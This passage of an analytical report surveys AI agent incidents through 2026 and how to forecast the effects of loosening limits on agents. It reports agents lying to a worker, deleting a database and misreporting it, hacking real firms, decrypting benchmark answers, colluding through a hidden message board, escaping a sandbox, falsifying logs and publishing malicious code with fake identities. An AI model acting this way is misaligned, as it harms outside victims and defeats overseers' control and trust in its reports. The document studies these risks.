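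Other people feared that a model with internet access would earn money, rent computers and copy itself onto them, which would make it very hard to switch off. Researchers started testing for this before OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The agents of 2023 were mostly incompetent

ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could gain resources and copy themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described the models as ineffective at this. In the best-known part of the tests, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

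A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and carried out GPT-4's steps on the site because the model had no browser of its own. GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself. The episode is therefore some evidence that a model would deceive a person to finish an assigned task. It is very poor evidence that the model could have done so alone, though people often retell it as a story about an AI system hiring a human by itself.

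ARC Evals' next tests relied less on human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the rest. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* reported similar results with a different agent, so the failures probably weren't due to a badly built scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests couldn't rule out that the next generation of models would succeed.

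In April 2023 an anonymous user publicly ran ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT in continuous mode, with instructions to destroy humanity and achieve immortality. It searched for information about nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. It achieved nothing of note. The run also couldn't show whether a model would develop such goals itself, because the user had chosen them.

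### Accidents

The first widely reported accident with an agent happened during ordinary work in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered, and Lemkin restored it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. Limiting the agent's access in this way could prevent a repeat regardless of what had gone wrong inside the model.

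A year later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a much more serious case of an agent acting against the wrong target. Anthropic had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises.

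In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. Across those runs, it took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also deleted records.

The model's mistake about which system it was attacking explains how the attack started, but not why it continued. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

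An unreleased research model did better in another exercise, but only after it had scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broken into one company's application. It then identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic first presented the stop as a sign that newer models might behave better. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

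### Cheating on tests

In early 2026, a harmless form of the cheating that worried Nakano and colleagues appeared while Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the web search benchmark. After ordinary searching, the model inferred that its question might come from a test. The Decoder reports that the model went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. The answers were encrypted, but the method and password were in public code, so Opus 4.6 wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, it found another copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

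Such actions were rare. In a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic reports that an improved check found three unintended solutions with a single agent (0.24% of the problems) and 11 with several agents working together (0.87%). These counts include answers that had leaked online, so they overstate how often the model decrypted anything. Anthropic reran the 11 problems with the leaks blocked, and the agents still got eight right.

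In July 2026, OpenAI's models cheated on a test in a way that harmed another company. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. It could only install software packages through Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores them.

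OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, some noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory's storage. One agent set up a message board there by putting messages in the names of new folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

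Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. They expected the grader to check how they had obtained the codes, so they didn't rely on them. OpenAI apparently hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the codes alone. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the grader, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

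The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) initially concluded that they were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had transcripts from about 1,300 runs, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Under either explanation, the agents on Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score.

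This is very close to what Nakano and colleagues described, including the agents' tendency toward tampering with the evidence used to judge them. Their argument also depended on training having rewarded similar tricks before, which isn't established. Anthropic looked for such a cause in its own models and found no single cause.

### Deceiving people to finish a task

Two other cases from 2026, both involving Claude Mythos 5, went much further than the accidents above. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, the model found a document telling a fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public library for Python packages. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for one. This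 failed, but it eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. Mythos 5 took that company's passwords and used them to get into a database.

Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic mostly accepted this explanation and called its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend.

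By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier conversation, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also edited the original run to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but did nearly the same things, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

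Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with the same model. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. AISI had deliberately given the seven models internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

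In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 did all of this without help, whereas three years earlier a researcher had to operate TaskRabbit for GPT-4.

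AISI found no resulting harm, though harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. Some prompts had misled the agent into treating the exercise as impossible within the rules, which probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. This is at most a partial explanation, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed.

### Did any model pursue a goal nobody had set?

No public case from 2023 to 2026 clearly shows a model pursuing a final goal of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the exercise. The models did pursue intermediate goals that nobody had set, such as getting money, gaining access to other computers and working with other agents. These are among the things people feared a model with its own goals would do, and they were dangerous even though the final goal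 was only to pass a test.

The OpenAI case is the hardest to classify. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which doesn't look like each agent simply maximising its own score. But they had all received similar instructions, and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so sharing information may have been the best strategy. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained at least one falsified command, always on a small scale.

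Most of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write while they work, which can be misleading. Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's reasoning in July and regretted doing so by September. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack because it also accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A model that hid a goal from its written reasoning would be even harder to detect.

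During 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely.

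METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report.

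Some evidence suggests that behaviour has also improved. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly badly about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

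### How common are such actions?

Public incident counts aren't enough to answer this question. The AI Incident Database added 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Between November 2023 and December 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to about 300 million. These figures suggest that incidents per user fell by about half, but the database also covers incidents such as faked videos and self-driving car crashes, and most ChatGPT users in 2024 weren't running agents. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of tasks that agents attempted, which companies rarely publish.

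The databases depend heavily on someone noticing an event and making it public, and the 2026 cases show how unreliable that is. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which had already reported the attack to the FBI. Companies also have little reason to tell anyone when an agent deletes an internal file.

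Databases also include events that harmed nobody. For example, the OECD's monitor has an entry on the BrowseComp case, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), with an AI-written summary. In a simple total, that entry counts the same as a break-in.

Developers' own records are better but still incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. That search started by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an accident like Replit's if everything happened on one machine. Many of the transcripts also came from training and test runs, so the results don't show how often such incidents happen to ordinary customers.

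The rate depends heavily on the situation. AISI saw unauthorised actions in about one in 12 runs of a hard hacking exercise with open internet access and no safeguards. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party. Anthropic expects the behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are on.

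### What restricting access achieved

The table compares the three groups of tests that reached real systems in 2026.

| Who ran the tests | How agents got internet access | Unauthorised activity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Seven runs broke into outside systems |
| AISI | Deliberately allowed | Ten runs targeted real people or organisations |
| OpenAI | Agents broke through the restriction | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |

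In the first two cases, a working restriction on internet access would probably have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. AISI's agents explored their test environment but never tried to break out of it, perhaps because they already had the access they needed.

OpenAI's agents had less access than ChatGPT's browser had in 2023, because they could fetch software packages but not ordinary web pages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with an internet connection. Fortune (2026) reports that in other incidents, which OpenAI did not date, the internal model also hacked its way out of a controlled environment but did not get into another company's systems.

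Read-only access protected people from the models of 2021 to 2024, partly because those models were too weak to get around it. There is no known case of ChatGPT's original browser escaping its restrictions. By 2026, the best models could find flaws in the software that enforced such restrictions, so the restrictions worked only to the extent that the software was secure.

Replit's accident meets the test set for this prediction, because an agent doing ordinary work caused real harm that nobody wanted, though the damage was small and reversible. The severe cases all came from exercises that told models to hack something, with safeguards reduced or switched off. They are weak evidence about the average user's agent, but they shouldn't be dismissed as artificial, because the victims were real. The mechanism that Nakano and colleagues feared has appeared in a recognisable form, but the more dramatic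 fear of a model going online to pursue a purpose of its own has not come true.

AISI has acknowledged that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Nakano and colleagues' rising burden of proof was meant to prevent this kind of lapse. AISI now requires a specific justification each time it gives a model under test access to the internet.

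## How can the effect of removing another limit be forecast?

AISI now needs a specific reason each time it gives a model internet access, but a reason isn't an estimate of what the access will do. Many of the early predictions about browsing and plugins estimated one part of the effect and treated it as the whole. A forecast for removing another affordance limit should answer five questions separately:

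1. What becomes reachable that people couldn't already reach by another route? Letting ChatGPT's browser submit forms gave hackers almost nothing, because they could already connect GPT-4 to a browser through the API.
2. Is the model reliable enough to use the new access? GPT-4 with plugins had most of the tools it needed for GAIA and still failed about six questions in seven.
3. How many people will use it? OpenAI's store offered about 1,000 plugins, and few caught on.
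4. Will attackers gain more from it than from their existing methods? Hidden text could take over Bing Chat in 2023, but ordinary scams were an easier way to steal.
5. How much will defences block? Anthropic's auto mode cut the share of browser scenarios in which an attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded from 63% to 0.8%.

For most harms the answers roughly multiply, so the total is small if any one of them is near zero. A forecast based on good evidence for only one answer can therefore be wrong. For example, someone who had seen only the hijacking demonstrations of 2023 could reasonably have predicted a wave of theft, and someone who had seen only AutoGPT could have predicted that agents would never matter.

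Multiplying also compounds the uncertainty. If the estimate for each of the five links could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12, since the errors add on a logarithmic scale and 3 to the power of √5 is about 12. Such a forecast should therefore give a wide range, and it may be most useful for showing which link most needs measuring.

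### Letting agents spend money without asking

Suppose 10 million people have agents that can shop for them, and the company stops requiring users to approve each purchase. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agents could already buy things with approval, so dropping the rule adds only the bad purchases that users would have stopped. Say users would have stopped half of them, because people often click "approve" without reading. Refunds, card checks and spending caps then block or reverse 60% of the purchases that get through. The number of extra mistaken purchases that stand is

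N × e × ½ × 0.4,

where N is the number of unapproved purchases and e is the share that the agent gets wrong. For theft, replace e with the chance that the agent reads a malicious page while shopping (1 in 10,000) times the chance that the page hijacks it (4%).

The table shows three models with exactly the same permission to spend.

| Per month | Unreliable model | Reliable model | Very reliable model |
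|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases the agent gets wrong | 30% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Users who switch approval off | 0.1% | 10% | 60% |
| Purchases by each of those users | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Unapproved purchases | 20,000 | 20 million | 300 million |
| Extra mistaken purchases that stand | 1,200 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Extra thefts that stand | Fewer than 1 | 16 | 240 |

Mistakes rise by half between the second model and the third. The third makes 90% fewer mistakes per purchase, but people trust it with 15 times as many purchases. A forecast based only on reliability would miss this increase, while a forecast based only on access would be the same for all three models. The benefits also grow. If each approval takes ten seconds, users of the very reliable model save about 830,000 hours a month.

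The number of thefts could change more abruptly. At $200 each, 240 thefts a month bring attackers a combined $48,000. If their malicious pages cost $50,000 a month to run, they lose money, and most will stick to other crimes. If the number of purchases then doubles, thefts double too, the pages become profitable, and attackers have a reason to make more. With ten times as many malicious pages, there would be 4,800 thefts a month, even though the model and its permissions hadn't changed.

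The least certain number is probably the share of bad purchases that users would have stopped. A company could measure it before dropping the approval rule by adding some deliberately wrong purchases to the approval requests and recording what share of them users reject. The higher that share, the more protection users would lose if the company removed the approval step.

Removing approval can also make ordinary software flaws more serious. In July 2026, Constantin reports, the company Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could take control of Claude for Chrome. Anthropic's extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's email or calendar, but it never checked that the click was real, so another extension could fake one with six lines of code. Manifold Security rated the flaw high severity, and critical for people who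 had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude for Chrome would then read their data silently.

### Existing methods cover different links

The most direct evidence on reliability comes from giving one model the same task with and without the new access. Lin (2026) ran this kind of test on teams of agents in *Do More Agents Help?*, keeping the model, tools and scoring the same across ten benchmarks. Five of the six team designs scored between 2.56 and 11.29 points below a single agent, and the sixth showed no clear difference. All of them used GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, so the result may already be out of date. Likewise, GPT-4's small gain from plugins on GAIA was a very poor predictor of how much tools would help later models. Companies need to repeat such tests with each new model, even if its permissions stay the same.

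A 2023 proposal from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research helps with the question of what becomes reachable. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any affordances it needed.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
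- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself. For example, a model that can't add six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find an online calculator.

Giving a model a browser doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it can greatly expand what it can do now and what it can reach. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want companies to audit every proposed change in affordances, not only the release of new models. They count an increase in users as such a change, and suggest that an agent should need a person's permission to go online, spend money, run code or start copies of itself.

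The idea of reachable capabilities has held up well. The paper warned that a very capable system might turn a small amount of access into much more, and OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they went from downloading software packages to breaking into Hugging Face. The paper also said that unreliability kept the systems of 2023 from making full use of scaffolds, but that slightly better systems might manage it. However, the framework helps list what could happen, not estimate how likely it is. It also gives little help in predicting whether attackers would prefer a different approach.

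Later tools and scaffolds can cheaply improve a model after it has been tested, so Davidson and colleagues treat any measurement of dangerous ability as a minimum. They propose a safety buffer, with developers introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability that worries them. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. Even at a 10% success rate, someone who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

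It is hard to know how large a buffer should be. One that allowed for scores doubling would have covered some differences between scaffolds, but it would have been far too small for BrowseComp, where Deep Research scored more than 20 times as high as GPT-4o with a browser. Davidson and colleagues think developers can use a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can cut them off. Developers of open models can't do this.

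Forecasters can also estimate future reliability from past trends. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods by fitting each to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. The method they chose for agents has two steps. It draws a straight line from a model's release date, t, to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

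rating = c·t + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·rating + b))).

The constants a, b, c and d come from the data on earlier models. In the comparison, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

Pimpale and colleagues used the method to predict that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. The gap between those forecasts is more than three times the method's typical error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they tested, scored about 33% in their own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. So the largest uncertainty was how much effort people would put into the scaffold. The method also left out the gains from letting models think for longer, and it covers only the reliability link.

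The S-shaped curve explains why a capability can seem to appear suddenly. If the underlying ability improves in equal steps, the score might go from 2% to 12%, then 50%, then 88%. An observer who starts paying attention only when the tool works half the time has missed the first two of these three steps.

The best evidence about adoption and defences comes from releasing the new permission in stages. Before each stage, a company could write down a numerical prediction, a date and a result that would make it stop. For example, it might predict that 10,000 users with a $50 limit will report mistakes in 1% to 3% of purchases within two months, and commit to restoring the approval step if the figure passes 5%. If the company chooses at random which users get the permission, it can also compare them with those who don't.

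Small trials are much less useful for predicting theft. If nobody steals anything in 10,000 purchases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. Over 300 million purchases, that would be 90,000 thefts. Attackers may also ignore the trial because there is too little to steal, so even a trial with no thefts would be weak evidence of how much theft to expect after a full release.

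AI systems may eventually make these estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A conditional question such as "How much will theft increase if this company drops its approval rule?" is hard to score because the company will either drop the rule or keep it, so only one outcome can be observed. Dropping the rule for a randomly chosen group of users helps here too, because both outcomes then occur.

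### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

Most people who forecast AI progress have recently underestimated it, whereas the enthusiasts of early 2023 expected too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18.

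| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
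| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on employment and GDP | Most expected none by now | None so far |

In the first row, task length is the time a skilled person would need. Todd's own forecast for that row, 6 hours by the end of 2026, seemed on track in October. Todd attributes several of the other misses to not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Another cause was uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often assumed a trend halfway between the old and the new, but the new one continued.

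These results don't justify expecting everything to happen sooner. The forecasts that were too slow mostly concerned what models can do and how much companies earn from them, while the forecast of little effect on jobs and output was right. Todd expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may even prove too optimistic. Reliability can therefore improve faster than expected while its wider effects take longer, as happened with programming tools. The misses also aren't independent evidence, because one unexpectedly fast trend could have caused most of them.

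Still, the record is a strong argument against waiting until a dangerous ability is obvious. A company that had planned to have safeguards for three-hour tasks ready in December 2026 would have been eight months late. Waiting is much easier to defend when the company can quickly restore the limit and undo the damage, as with small purchases that a shop will refund, than when a mistake is permanent.

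### Limits that companies are relaxing now

#### Lasting memory

An agent with lasting memory can learn its user's preferences, but it can also keep an attacker's instructions after the page that contained them is gone, as in the memory attacks of 2023 and July 2026. Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of planting a malicious instruction in its memory. If the software clears the memory every night, the chance that it contains one at the end of any day is about 0.1%. If the software never clears the memory, that chance is about 31% after a year. The risk depends on how long memories last and whether anything checks them, so a test that covers only one session would miss most of it.

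#### Long runs without supervision

Reliability is improving quickly here, as shown by models handling three-hour tasks sooner than expected. But an 80% success rate still means that one run in five fails. Forecasters need to consider how hard those failures are to fix, since someone can easily add a missing section to a report but may struggle to restore a deleted database.

Short tests may also overstate how well a model will do in long runs. In the PyPI case, fresh copies of Mythos 5 showed better judgment than the copy that had been working for a long time. Developers should therefore test a model's judgment late in a run as well as at the start.

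#### Agents working with other agents

This limit has the best new evidence, and most of it suggests that tests of a single agent poorly predict how a group will behave. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together well when one uses another like a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as equals with separate goals.

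Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the model working alone, the largest gap among the five models.

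In another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than a single agent, the smallest gap of the five. Anyone who tested only this job would have concluded that the teams were nearly as safe as a single agent.

In the sepsis job, much of the difference came from agents keeping to their own parts. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety specification reliably helped, but asking agents to review each other's work didn't. Other teams may fail for different reasons, because Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models and agents keeping to their own parts was a weaker explanation for the news job.

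Agents that work for different people have similar problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in four settings where people shared something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, groups with a separate agent for each person did worse than one agent serving everyone. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result when one agent served everyone and 30% when each person had their own. As groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

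The solutions varied by setting. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For shared food orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering until they had read each other's messages. This matters outside the laboratory because DoorDash already lets several people's agents add to the same order, as Paliskara and colleagues point out in a post about the study.

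Teams of agents can still find flaws for attackers or defenders that separate agents would miss. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's multi-agent study in which 45 agents shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for flaws. They found 266, whereas agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much output. The advantage mostly disappeared when Anthropic compared only the code that both groups had been told to search, where the cost per flaw was about the same. But the two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the main benefit was that the team looked in different places. A forecast of what attackers gain from teams should therefore include flaws that nobody would otherwise have looked for, as well as any savings.

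#### Control of laboratory equipment

There is much less evidence on how much equipment helps, and no controlled trial has measured it. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes connected a model to a cloud laboratory in 2023, and Davidson and colleagues warned that further improvements to such systems could make them useful for producing weapons.

Access to cloud laboratories could add more than web access seems to. In Hong's trial, the main obstacle for novices was practical skill, and machines that carry out the steps could remove that obstacle. But cloud laboratories are few compared with websites, and they can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. The forecast depends mainly on how well those checks work. A large safety buffer is easiest to justify here because a mistake could be irreversible.

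### Is one history enough to learn from?

An obvious objection is that browsing and plugins are a single case. The six groups of predictions from 2023 concerned the same few companies and models, and when the models improved, most of the outcomes changed together. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information as

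n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With six results and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7.

The objection rules out using this history to calculate a typical delay or amount of harm, so a forecaster can't conclude that serious misuse arrives two years after a company removes a limit. It weakens the method much less, because one case is enough to prove that models can have access for years before they can use it, or that attackers can ignore a weakness they could exploit. The forecaster still has to measure each link again for the new limit.

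Other industries can provide more cases. Banks have repeatedly raised the amount that customers can pay with a contactless card without entering a PIN, which is much like letting an agent spend without approval. Fraud figures from before and after each increase would be a better starting point for the spending forecast than anything that happened to ChatGPT plugins.
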